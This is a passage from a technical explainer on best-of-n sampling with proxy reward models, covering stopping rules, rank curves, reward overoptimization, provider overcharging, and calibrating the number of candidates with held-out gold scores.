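Suppose that we deduct 0.005 for each candidate and 0.01 for each second of waiting. If the best rank after the first batch is 0.80, the best size for the second batch is 11. That batch adds 0.067 after the deduction for its candidates, so it is worth waiting up to 6.7 seconds for. If the best rank is 0.85, the best size is 9, and the batch is worth waiting only about 2.5 seconds for.

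The system predicts that the second batch will probably take as long as the first, because a busy server or a long prompt usually slows down both. If the first batch took two seconds, the system should draw the second at a rank of either 0.80 or 0.85. If the first took four seconds, it should continue at 0.80 but stop at 0.85. If the first took ten seconds, it should stop at either rank. The system therefore stops at a lower rank when the first batch is slower.

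Jacobson and colleagues tested this rule in simulations using scores from real language models and reward models, in 24 combinations of model, reward model and dataset. They drew the delays from a probability model with an average of five seconds. They converted delay to an equivalent number of candidates, added it to the number of candidates used, and measured how much the rule reduced this total while matching the average rank of best-of-40. The results below assume that delays are highly variable and that the first batch's delay, adjusted for batch size, exactly predicts the second's.

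| Share of delay proportional to batch size | Candidates equal in cost to one second | Saving with average delay | Saving with measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| None | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Half | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| All | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| All | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

Measuring the delay helps most when larger batches take proportionally longer and waiting matters a lot. Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to be between the extremes, where even perfect prediction saves only 2.6%, which may not justify building the predictor. They haven't yet tested the rule on a live server. They also point out that users may get a worse answer just because they sent their request at a busy time.

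When there is no penalty for waiting, the two-batch rule saves 10.1% of draws. With the true ranks, it would save 25.0%, and drawing one at a time with the true ranks would save 48.75%. Limiting the system to two batches therefore loses about half of the possible saving, and estimating the ranks loses more than half of what remains.

Estimating the rank of the best candidate is hard because few scores lie near the top. With 15 candidates, the exponential fit puts the rank 0.019 too high on average, which makes the system stop too early. Jacobson and colleagues correct this with a model trained on other prompts, but a simple correction of the same kind still leaves a typical error of about 0.05.

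Uncertainty about the rank is also a reason to continue. If the best candidate's rank is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0, one more draw adds 0.02 in the first case and nothing in the second, for an average of 0.01. Using the average rank of 0.9 would give an expected gain of only 0.005. Jacobson and colleagues therefore predict a distribution for the rank and average the gain over it.

### Saving draws does not protect quality

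All of these methods maximise the proxy score, or a quantity computed from it, minus a penalty for drawing, so they save compute but don't by themselves prevent true quality from falling. A limit found for best-of-n doesn't carry over to a sequential rule with the same average number of draws. Best-of-10 gives an average rank of 0.91 and a KL divergence of 1.4 nats. Stopping at the first candidate ranked 0.9 or higher also takes ten draws on average, but the accepted candidate always comes from the top tenth, so the average rank is 0.95 and the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Whether true quality suffers depends on the proxy's errors within that top tenth.

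Cutting the cost per draw to a tenth raises the threshold τ from 0.9 to 0.968, just as it raises the best fixed count. A developer who doubts the proxy's ranking of the top candidates should therefore cap τ as well as the number of draws. In UCB Pandora's box, lowering the benchmark from the 99th to the 90th percentile has a similar effect to capping τ, because candidates get no extra credit for scoring above the benchmark. Choosing the right percentile still requires gold scores.

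### When the provider decides when to stop

A model provider that charges for each candidate and also applies the stopping rule earns more by continuing for longer than necessary. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses this incentive for majority voting, in which a system draws several answers and returns the most common one. Stopping rules for majority voting depend on how far the answers agree rather than on scores. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou) presents one such rule, which uses prior information about the answers, and proves that tracking the counts of only the two most frequent answers is enough for asymptotic optimality.

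Qiu and colleagues study a provider that commits to a stopping rule and shows the customer every answer it drew. They prove that a dishonest provider can still add answers that each appear necessary under the rule. It can add more when the two leading answers are almost equally likely, which tends to happen on hard questions. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, science and question answering, the number of added answers was heavy-tailed, meaning that very large additions were rare but not negligible. Even the best audit Qiu and colleagues could design with a false-accusation rate below 10% left considerable room for overcharging. They also extend the experiments to best-of-n.

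Customers can avoid the problem by requesting candidates and applying the stopping rule themselves, although this adds delay. They can also agree on a fixed number of candidates, which gives up the saving from early stopping but makes the bill predictable. A fixed price per prompt removes the provider's incentive to draw too many candidates, but the provider then earns more by stopping too soon, so the customer has to check the quality of the answers.

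Averages over many prompts may reveal more than the record of a single prompt. In the example with a threshold of 0.9, an honest provider needs ten draws per prompt on average, and over 1,000 prompts the average would rarely differ from ten by more than 0.6. A reported average of 12 would be suspicious. To check a real service this way, the customer needs an independent estimate of an honest provider's average, for example by running the same model and scorer on a sample of the prompts.

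## When more candidates lower true quality

The stopping rules so far assume that candidates with higher proxy scores are better on average. If that isn't true of the highest-scoring candidates, selecting from more candidates can lower quality even when they cost nothing. To predict whether quality will fall, and at what n, a developer needs to know how the gold score changes with proxy-score rank.

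### The rank curve

The *rank curve* Q(u) is the average gold score of candidates with score rank u. If 70% of the programs at rank 0.9 work, then Q(0.9) = 0.7. The curve rises when a higher proxy score always means a better candidate on average, but it bends down near u = 1 when the proxy overrates the candidates at the top of its ranking.

The winner's rank in best-of-n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average gold score is

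V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

A candidate at rank u wins if the other n − 1 all rank below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. The factor n is there because any of the n candidates could be the winner. Khalaf and colleagues set up this way of analysing best-of-n. Gui and colleagues, who credit them for it, derive what one more candidate adds:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

Here dQ(u) is the change in the rank curve over a tiny step at u. A new candidate changes the selection only if it outranks the current winner, and the expected gold score then changes by the difference in Q between their ranks. The step at u is part of that difference if the old winner ranks below u and the new candidate ranks above it. All n earlier candidates rank below u with probability uⁿ, and the new candidate ranks above u with probability 1 − u. For the straight line Q(u) = u, the integral is 1/((n+1)(n+2)),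 which is the gain in rank found earlier.

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the value of a tenth candidate depends mostly on the slope of the rank curve near rank 0.9, and the value of a hundredth on the slope near 0.99. If the curve never falls, no additional candidate can lower average quality. As n grows, V(n) approaches the curve's height at rank 1.

Both formulas also work for a set of prompts if Q is the average of their rank curves. The formulas assume no two candidates have the same score. When candidates tie, Gui and colleagues give each one the average gold score of the tied group.

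### An example with a peak at six candidates

Suppose that the rank curve is

Q(u) = 0.4 + 0.4u − 0.3u²⁰.

The last term is negligible for most candidates, since u²⁰ is below 0.001 at u = 0.7. The curve rises from 0.4 at the lowest rank to 0.73 at rank 0.87, then falls to 0.5 at the highest rank. The highest-scoring 2% of candidates are worse than the average candidate.

The average of uᵏ over the winner's rank is n/(n+k), so

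V(n) = 0.4 + 0.4·n/(n+1) − 0.3·n/(n+20).

| n | Average gold score V(n) | Added by one more candidate | Net value at 0.005 per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.0537 | 0.581 |
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.0033 | 0.650 |
| 6 | 0.674 | −0.0014 | 0.644 |
| 16 | 0.643 | −0.0032 | 0.563 |
| 64 | 0.565 | −0.0007 | 0.245 |

True quality peaks at n = 6, and from n = 44 onwards best-of-n does worse than a single draw. The winner's average rank still rises from 0.86 at n = 6 to 0.98 at n = 64, so anyone watching only the proxy score would see steady improvement.

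The peak comes so early because the gain from each added candidate shrinks faster than the loss. Going from n to n + 1 candidates adds 0.4/((n+1)(n+2)) through the rising part of the formula and subtracts 6/((n+20)(n+21)) through the falling part. At n = 5, the gain is 0.0095 and the loss is 0.0092. At n = 6, the gain is 0.0071 and the loss is 0.0085.

If each candidate costs 0.005, the best number is 4, because the fifth adds only 0.0033.

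### Stopping at a threshold

Suppose instead that the system draws candidates one at a time and accepts the first with a rank above 0.75. It makes four draws on average, and the accepted candidate's average gold score is 0.693. No fixed n, however large, gives an average that high.

Best-of-4 uses the same number of draws but has less control over the rank of the candidate it returns. In 32% of cases all four candidates rank below 0.75, so it returns one of those, while the threshold rule never returns a candidate below 0.75. The threshold rule accepts one of the bad candidates in the top 2% of ranks in 8.0% of cases, only slightly more often than best-of-4, at 7.8%. Raising the fixed number of candidates to 6 lowers the share of winners below 0.75 to 18%, but raises the share from the top 2% to 11%.

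The advantage disappears if the threshold is too high. At the same cost of 0.005, the rule from the previous section, which aims to maximise score rank, sets the threshold at 0.9. This takes ten draws and gives a gold score of only 0.653. If the cost falls to 0.0005, the threshold rises to 0.968 and the gold score drops to 0.573, which is lower than that of a single draw.

The remedy is to apply the reservation rule to Q(u), the expected gold score of a candidate at rank u, instead of to its rank or raw score. The reservation value τ then solves E[(Q(u) − τ)₊] = c, where c is the penalty for each draw. With c = 0.005, τ is 0.692. Q(u) is above 0.692 only between ranks 0.73 and 0.94, so the system accepts the first candidate in that range and rejects any ranked above or below it.

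| Rule | Average draws | Gold score | Net value at 0.005 per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| First rank above 0.75 | 4 | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| First rank above 0.9 | 10 | 0.653 | 0.603 |
| First rank between 0.73 and 0.94 | 4.8 | 0.716 | 0.692 |

As draws take less compute, this rule narrows the range around the top of the rank curve, so the gold score rises towards 0.73. If the system reaches its cap without accepting a candidate, it should return the one with the highest Q(u), which may not have the highest proxy score.

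Rejecting the highest-scoring candidates makes sense only if the developer has good evidence that the curve falls there. Getting that evidence requires gold scores for candidates near the top. The system must also be able to estimate the rank of each new candidate. With weaker evidence, a moderate threshold such as 0.75 is a reasonable compromise, since it gets about half the improvement over best-of-4 in this example.

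### Which errors make the curve fall

Whether the rank curve bends down depends on the distribution of the proxy's very large errors. Suppose half of the programs for a problem work. A working program has a gold score of 1, a broken one has a gold score of 0, and the proxy score is the gold score plus an error. A program with a proxy score of 8 either works and has an error of 7 or is broken and has an error of 8. The odds that it works are the density of errors of 7 among working programs divided by the density of errors of 8 among broken ones.

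The table gives the probability that a program works, with one column for each of four kinds of error. In the first three columns, the error is independent of whether the program works. In the last, the error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for working programs and 2 for broken ones.

| Proxy score | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Laplace, scale 1 | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal, larger for broken programs |
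|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 8 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.62 | under 0.01 |
| 16 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.56 | under 0.01 |

The density of normal errors falls by a larger factor with each added unit of error. An error of 8 is about 1,800 times rarer than an error of 7, so a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a working program. As n grows, the selected program becomes more likely to work.

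The density of a Laplace distribution falls by the same factor, here about 2.7, for each unit further from the peak. Once the score is above 1, a higher score therefore doesn't make the program any more likely to work. Quality levels off at 73%, and additional candidates are wasted but harmless.

Student's t distribution looks roughly like a normal distribution in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. It is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. An error of 16 is nearly as likely as one of 15, so a score of 16 is little evidence of whether the program works, and the probability that it does moves back towards 50%. Gui and colleagues calculate that in this example quality peaks at n = 11. With five degrees of freedom, which makes extreme errors rarer, the peak is between 22 and 24. Tripling the errors lowers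 these peaks but barely changes the n at which they occur.

Gui and colleagues prove the same three outcomes for any gold score that has an upper and a lower limit, provided the error is independent of the gold score. As n grows, the average gold score approaches the highest possible value with normal errors, levels off somewhere above average with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors. The limits matter because without them an extreme proxy score could also come from a candidate of extreme quality. Even without the limits, the rank curve never falls if the errors are independent and follow a normal or Laplace distribution.

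Independence between error and quality matters more. In the last column of the table, the errors are normal and average zero, yet only 14% of programs that score 4 work. A broken program needs an error of two standard deviations to score 4, while a working one needs three. As the score rises, the wider spread of errors among broken programs increasingly outweighs the one-point advantage of working programs, so as n grows, best-of-n almost always selects a broken program. More generally, when errors are normal but their spread varies with quality, best-of-n eventually selects candidates of whatever quality has the widest spread. If those candidates are below average, best-of-n does worse than random choice.

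### How soon the decline appears

To test these predictions, Gui and colleagues simulated 54 combinations of nine error types and six correlations between proxy and gold scores, ranging from 0.5 to 0.95. They drew gold scores from a uniform distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For each combination, they generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

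Gui and colleagues found that 24 curves turned down, 20 were highest at n = 512, and 10 levelled off or were inconclusive. All the downturns came from Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, each of which produced a downturn at every correlation. Normal and Laplace errors produced none. When they repeated the simulation with normal gold scores, which have no upper limit, the number of downturns fell to 17.

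The proof shows that t errors with 30 degrees of freedom also bring quality back to the average eventually, but this happens so slowly that the simulated curves were still rising at n = 512. A developer who never draws more than 512 candidates can treat these errors as normally distributed.

With a more accurate proxy, true quality starts to decline at a larger n and falls less. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the drop after it from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02. The better proxy still has heavy-tailed errors, but they dominate only at higher ranks, which best-of-n rarely reaches when n is small.

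If a fault affects only the top share δ of ranks, it can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of gold scores. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this limit is 6% of the range at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000. A similar bound applies to occasional scoring failures. If a formatting problem gives one score in 10,000 a heavy-tailed error and the rest have normal errors, quality will eventually return to the average as n grows, but at n = 64 the failures can change it by at most 0.64% of the range.

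Gui and colleagues also simulated normal errors whose size varied with quality. All six curves were still rising at n = 512 when better candidates had larger errors, but four of the six turned down when worse candidates did, with peaks between n = 4 and n = 32. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations. Since no candidate could be more than 1.73 standard deviations above average, best-of-n must have ended up worse than picking one candidate at random. In one of the four cases that declined, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so good accuracy across all candidates doesn't rule out a decline.

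### What is known about errors in real reward models

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the effect of accepting only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. A sequential rule that takes the first good-enough candidate selects this way. They prove that if the error is independent of the gold score, heavy-tailed and sufficiently more prone to extremes than the gold score, the average gold score falls back to the average for unselected output. If large errors instead become rare faster than under any exponential distribution, and the gold score has no upper limit, the average gold score grows without limit. Laplace errors fall between these two cases.

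To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. The smaller model's scores for random sequences of tokens were also approximately normal, but Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues take the approximately normal scores as a strong sign that the errors aren't heavy-tailed, because heavy-tailed errors would rarely combine with gold scores to produce proxy scores that look normal.

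If the errors were also independent of quality, selecting from more candidates would keep improving the output. But Gao and colleagues observed a decline in quality with their reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depended on quality, although they don't rule out that the errors were heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which selection can gain only a limited amount because the error depends on quality. Suppose gold scores are normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right for candidates more than one unit from the average, and for all others it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none are heavy-tailed. Yet a candidate with a proxy score above 6 is about a million times more likely to be an ordinary candidate with a large error than a truly exceptional one.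 As the threshold rises, the average gold score of accepted candidates approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state. This is because the ordinary candidates closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold. With independent normal errors, the average would grow without limit.

Gui and colleagues tested Starling and other reward models on Python problems from MBPP+. The program Starling chose from 32 candidates was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a single draw. Across the six reward models that failed in this way, the wrong programs that scored near the top were typically about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to be valid Python and to include documentation. This is the pattern to expect if the reward models overrate a particular kind of wrong program, but Gui and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish what caused the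 high scores.

A developer therefore can't conclude from the distribution of proxy scores alone that a large n is safe. With gold scores, the developer can check whether the candidates with the highest proxy scores are better than those slightly below them.

### How many times quality can turn

In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Khalaf and colleagues state that for any true reward with upper and lower limits, average quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If this were true, quality that declined after a peak would never recover.

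The claim is false in this general form. Take the rank curve

Q(u) = 0.4 + 0.4u − 0.4u²⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰⁰,

which always lies between 0.4 and 0.9. It rises until rank 0.85, falls until rank 0.996 and then climbs steeply to 0.9. This could happen if the highest-scoring few percent are mostly polished mistakes, while the very highest scores go to excellent answers. The average gold score is

V(n) = 0.4 + 0.4·n/(n+1) − 0.4·n/(n+20) + 0.5·n/(n+1000).

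| n | 1 | 5 | 20 | 115 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.581 | 0.656 | 0.591 | 0.507 | 0.657 | 0.855 |

Quality peaks at n = 5, falls by 0.15 to its lowest point near n = 115, and then rises towards 0.9. Khalaf and colleagues also give a test that uses only the slopes at the two ends of the rank curve. Both slopes are positive here, so the test wrongly predicts steady improvement.

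The proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often an average can change sign when the function being averaged stays fixed and only the probabilities change. In the proof, the function is the gold score multiplied by (1/n + log u), which changes with n. For each n, this function changes sign once, but the rank where this happens moves towards 1 as n grows, so the theorem doesn't apply.

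Gui and colleagues prove the correct condition, which is that V(n) has no more turning points than Q(u). V(n) may have fewer, because averaging over ranks can smooth out a small dip. If Q(u) has a single peak, the claim of Khalaf and colleagues holds, and the first n at which adding another candidate doesn't help is the best n overall.

When the rank curve has a single peak, the marginal-value formula shows why true quality keeps falling once it starts to fall. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) at rank u is multiplied by u each time n increases by one, so weights below the peak, where the curve rises, shrink faster than weights above it, where the curve falls. Once the losses from the falling part outweigh the gains from the rising part, they do so for every larger n.

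Averaging over prompts can produce a rank curve with several turns even if every prompt's curve has a single peak. Gui and colleagues give the example of easy prompts whose curves peak at a low rank and hard prompts whose curves peak at a much higher one. A developer who suspects such a mixture should look at the groups separately.

Extra turning points can also cause software that searches for the best n to choose the wrong one. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the point where the slope of average quality is zero. In the example above, the slope is zero near n = 5 and near n = 115, so the search could return the worst setting instead of the best. Comparing V(n) at several values of n avoids this mistake.

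The later rise seldom justifies drawing more candidates. In the example, quality doesn't regain its early peak until n is almost 1,000. Going from 5 candidates to 10,000 adds 0.20 to the gold score, or about 0.00002 per extra candidate, so it is worthwhile only if a gain that small justifies drawing each one.

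## Finding the peak with held-out gold scores

The rank curves in the examples so far were made up. For a real model and proxy, the developer must estimate the curve from a calibration set, which is a sample of prompts whose candidates have both proxy and gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration. The developer uses the gold scores to choose n, and afterwards the system selects by the proxy alone.

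### The procedure

1. Choose prompts that resemble the ones users will send, in similar proportions.
2. Draw a pool of K candidates for each prompt, using the same model and sampling settings as the live system. K has to be at least as large as the largest n under consideration.
3. Score every candidate with the proxy, in the format the live system will use, and get gold scores.
4. Sort each prompt's candidates by proxy score and compute the average gold score of best-of-n for each n up to K.
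5. Split the prompts at random into two halves. On the first half, subtract the cost of n candidates from the gold score and choose the cap with the highest net value.
6. On the second half, measure how much that cap gains or loses against the current setting. Then swap the halves and repeat.

The split has to be by prompt. Candidates for the same prompt share its difficulty, so if they are divided between the halves, the second half is not an independent check.

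Swapping the halves gives two caps, each tested on prompts that weren't used to choose it. If the caps are 8 and 32, and neither does clearly better in the held-out tests, the curve is probably flat between them or the sample is too small to tell. In that case, 8 is the better choice because it takes less compute.

Gold scores are usually the main expense. With 500 prompts and 256 candidates each, the developer needs 128,000 of them, which may be feasible for a test suite but not for expert reviewers. The developer can reduce this number by skipping candidates that would almost never win. With K = 256, the winner of best-of-16 comes from the top 64 candidates more than 99% of the time, and this percentage is even higher for larger n. A developer choosing between n = 16 and n = 64 can therefore get gold scores for only the top quarter. Comparing these settings with a single draw also requires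 gold scores for a random sample of the rest.

### One pool gives the whole curve

The developer doesn't need a new set of candidates for each n. Let r₍ⱼ₎ be the gold score of the candidate with the jth lowest proxy score in the pool. If we pick n of the K candidates at random, the jth one wins when it is among the n and the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 below it. The average gold score of the winner is therefore

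Σⱼ C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n) · r₍ⱼ₎,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a.

Suppose a pool has five programs. Ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, their gold scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Only the third and fourth programs work, so only their weights matter.

| n | Weight of the third program | Weight of the fourth program | Average gold score |
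|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For this prompt the best n is 2. With all five candidates, best-of-n always returns the broken program with the highest proxy score. One pool of five is far too little data to set a cap, so the developer averages these curves over all the prompts.

Gui and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for every n up to K. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of estimator because it has less random error than repeatedly drawing n candidates from the pool and averaging the results. The binomial coefficients become enormous in large pools, so working with their logarithms is safer. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which uses 256 candidates per prompt, computes the weights with log-gamma functions for this reason.

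Gui and colleagues also prove that the estimated curve can't change direction more often than the average gold scores do when listed by rank. In the example, the gold scores and the curve each rise once and fall once. Someone who sees a surprising peak can therefore find which candidates produced it by checking the average gold score at each rank.

The estimate is least reliable near n = K, where it depends on a single candidate per prompt. Using a pool two or four times as large as the biggest n of interest makes the estimate more reliable at that n. Beyond that, adding prompts usually helps more than adding candidates, since prompts differ from one another.

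### Solving for the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune solves an equation for the peak instead of comparing values of n. It treats n as a continuous number. The derivative of the winner's rank density with respect to n is (1 + n·log u)·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average gold score stops changing where

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it, so a slightly larger n moves weight from the lower ranks to the higher ones. At the solution, the gold score lost from the lower ranks equals the gold score gained from the higher ones.

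HedgeTune converts proxy scores to ranks and replaces the integral with a sum over the calibration data. It then finds the root numerically, for example by bisection, and rounds it to a whole number. To penalize drawing more candidates, the developer can set the integral equal to c instead of zero.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with a gold score proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at rank 12/13. The average gold score of best-of-n is then proportional to n/((n+12)(n+13)), and the root is √156, or about 12.5. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie exactly, both averaging 0.68 if the best possible candidate scores 1, compared with 0.19 for a single draw and 0.32 for best-of-80.

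They also ran two experiments with language models. In the first, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small Pythia model and used a reward model's scores as the gold scores. They made the proxy equal to the gold score except among the top 5 to 20% of summaries, where they reversed the order. As n grew, the selected summary's chance of beating a random summary by at least 10% rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak. This confirms that the algorithm works when gold scores are plentiful and the proxy's flaw is simple, but an experiment with only one prompt can't show whether a cap chosen on some prompts suits others.

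The second experiment used proxies with errors that arose in training. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had answered 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts 12,600 times each, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by that reward model. For half the variants, they added noise to 25% of the labels. They then used the proxies to score the responses to 800 of the prompts.

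The gold score sometimes peaked and then declined even with clean labels, but the decline was more pronounced with noisy labels or when the proxy had learned from fewer comparisons. In some runs, the gold score fell from the second candidate onwards, so the best n was 1. In others, with 20,000 or 80,000 noisy comparisons, it fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at large n.

The root can be a low point on curves like these, so a developer who uses HedgeTune should check its answer against the estimated curve. But once the curve is available, its highest point is easy to read off. Khalaf and colleagues note that ordinary hyperparameter search, trying several settings, can find a good one for the trained proxies. Solving an equation is more useful for selection rules with a continuous setting, which have no short list of values to compare.

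### Fitting a formula to the curve

Gao and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 and looked for a formula that describes the whole curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n they found that the gain in gold score over a single draw was close to

d·(α − β·d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The α term is the initial improvement, and the β term is the loss that eventually outweighs it. The gain is highest at d = α/(2β). To fit the formula, a developer can divide each measured gain by d and draw a straight line through the results, since gain/d = α − β·d.

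Suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, with gold scores measured in standard deviations. The peak is then at d = 1.5, which is a KL divergence of 2.25 nats, or n ≈ 25.

| n | 4 | 8 | 16 | 25 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 2.43 |
| Gain in gold score | 0.351 | 0.418 | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.277 |

The curve is very flat around the peak. If each candidate costs 0.005, the best n is 10, because the 11th adds only 0.0043.

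The evidence for the formula is unusually good in the setting where it was developed. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Their gold scores came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and they used proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The fitted α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes.

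For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a different formula, d·(α − β·log d), with its own constants, which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 again, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL of 55 nats, compared with 2.25 nats for best-of-n. The two methods would have different constants in practice, but the example shows why a KL limit for one can't be used for the other. They warn that the formula probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Using it to choose among training checkpoints is a separate problem.

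With positive constants, the best-of-n formula always predicts a peak followed by an unending decline, but later work has found other curves. Gui and colleagues proved that the gold score can also keep rising or level off for independent normal and Laplace errors. With Khalaf and colleagues' trained proxies, some curves fell first and rose later. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are either right or wrong and derives four patterns, including steady improvement and decline after a peak. The pattern depends on how the highest scores of right and wrong answers are distributed.

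Using the formula to predict a peak beyond the data is also risky. If the true β in the example is 0.2 but the fitted value is off by a quarter, the predicted peak is n = 147 at β = 0.15 or n = 10 at β = 0.25. A small error in β becomes a large error in n because n grows exponentially with the square of d. Within the range of the data, the formula can still help smooth out noise if it agrees with the finite-pool estimates.

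### How uncertain the peak is

The estimated gold score at the chosen peak tends to be too high, for the same reason that a winning proxy score does. If n = 8, 16, 32 and 64 are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.018, the highest of the four will look about 0.018 better than it is, on average. Estimates from the same pools have correlated errors, so the actual bias is smaller but still upward. Scoring the chosen n on the held-out half removes this bias because those prompts had no influence on the choice.

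To compare two settings, the developer should compute the difference in gold score for each prompt and average the differences. Prompts vary greatly in difficulty, and this variation cancels when both settings use the same prompts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin of error with N prompts is 1.96·0.4/√N, so a margin of 0.02 takes about 1,540 prompts. With separate prompts for each setting, and a standard deviation of 0.45 in gold scores between prompts, the same margin would take about 3,900 prompts per setting.

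With 1,540 prompts, the developer has only a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02, because half the time the estimate will fall below 0.02 and the interval will include zero. An 80% chance takes about 3,140 prompts. For many products, a difference that small doesn't justify collecting so many gold scores, and the developer can use the smaller n.

An ordinary 95% interval is right 95% of the time for one comparison chosen in advance, but a developer who looks for the biggest drop among 18 values of n will often find one that appears real but is due to chance. *Simultaneous intervals* are wide enough to cover all the comparisons together 95% of the time. To compute them, the developer can resample the prompts many times, keeping each prompt's candidates together, and recalculate the whole curve each time. For each resample, the developer records the largest deviation from the original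 curve, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations then replaces 1.96 as the number of standard errors on each side of the interval.

Gui and colleagues used simultaneous intervals when they tested four reward models on mathematics problems. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K. Each reward model scored the answers once with the question and once without it, which gave 16 curves across the two datasets. Thirteen of these peaked at an n below 256, but only one had a drop after its peak that was clearly more than noise. Capping n at the other 12 peaks would have meant acting on differences that might have been noise.

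When several values of n have estimates too close to separate, the developer can use the *one-standard-error rule*, which is to choose the smallest n whose estimate is within one standard error of the best estimate. With paired data, the relevant standard error is that of the difference between the two estimates.

Suppose the fitted curve above holds and a developer measures n = 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on 500 prompts. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.018. The best estimate is 0.449, at n = 32. The estimate at n = 16 is 0.003 lower, which is within one standard error, and the estimate at n = 8 is 0.031 lower, which is not, so the rule chooses 16. The rule is designed to favour smaller values because they take less compute and stay further from any decline. If the developer has already subtracted a penalty for generating the candidates, the rule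 applies to the net values in the same way.

### What the calibration can't rule out

A pool with K candidates per prompt provides little information about values of n above K, however many prompts it has. A fault that affects only the top fraction δ of ranks has little effect until n is near 1/δ. The formatting problem from the previous section, which affected one score in 10,000, would appear for only 2.5% of prompts with 256 candidates each, but for 63% of prompts at n = 10,000.

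Gui and colleagues prove that for any estimated curve up to K, another possible curve is almost identical up to K but eventually returns to the average quality of a single draw. So if K is 64 and the estimated gold score is still rising at n = 64, the cap should be 64 or lower until the developer has a larger pool.

The calibration also depends on the gold score being accurate for the candidates the proxy scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a strong language model as a judge, or a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. Either may share some of the proxy's weaknesses. If both the proxy and the gold score overrate long and confident answers, the gold score can keep rising while people like the answers less. The held-out half would not reveal this, because the same model scores it.

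One check on the gold score is to have people compare the winners at two values of n, such as 8 and 64, without telling them which is which. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on the preference rate is about 10 percentage points. That is too wide to fine-tune n, but the comparison would reveal a serious failure of the gold score.

The calibration applies to one combination of generator, proxy and type of prompt. Gao and colleagues did find that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence when they replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, but both generators belonged to the same family and had the same kind of training.

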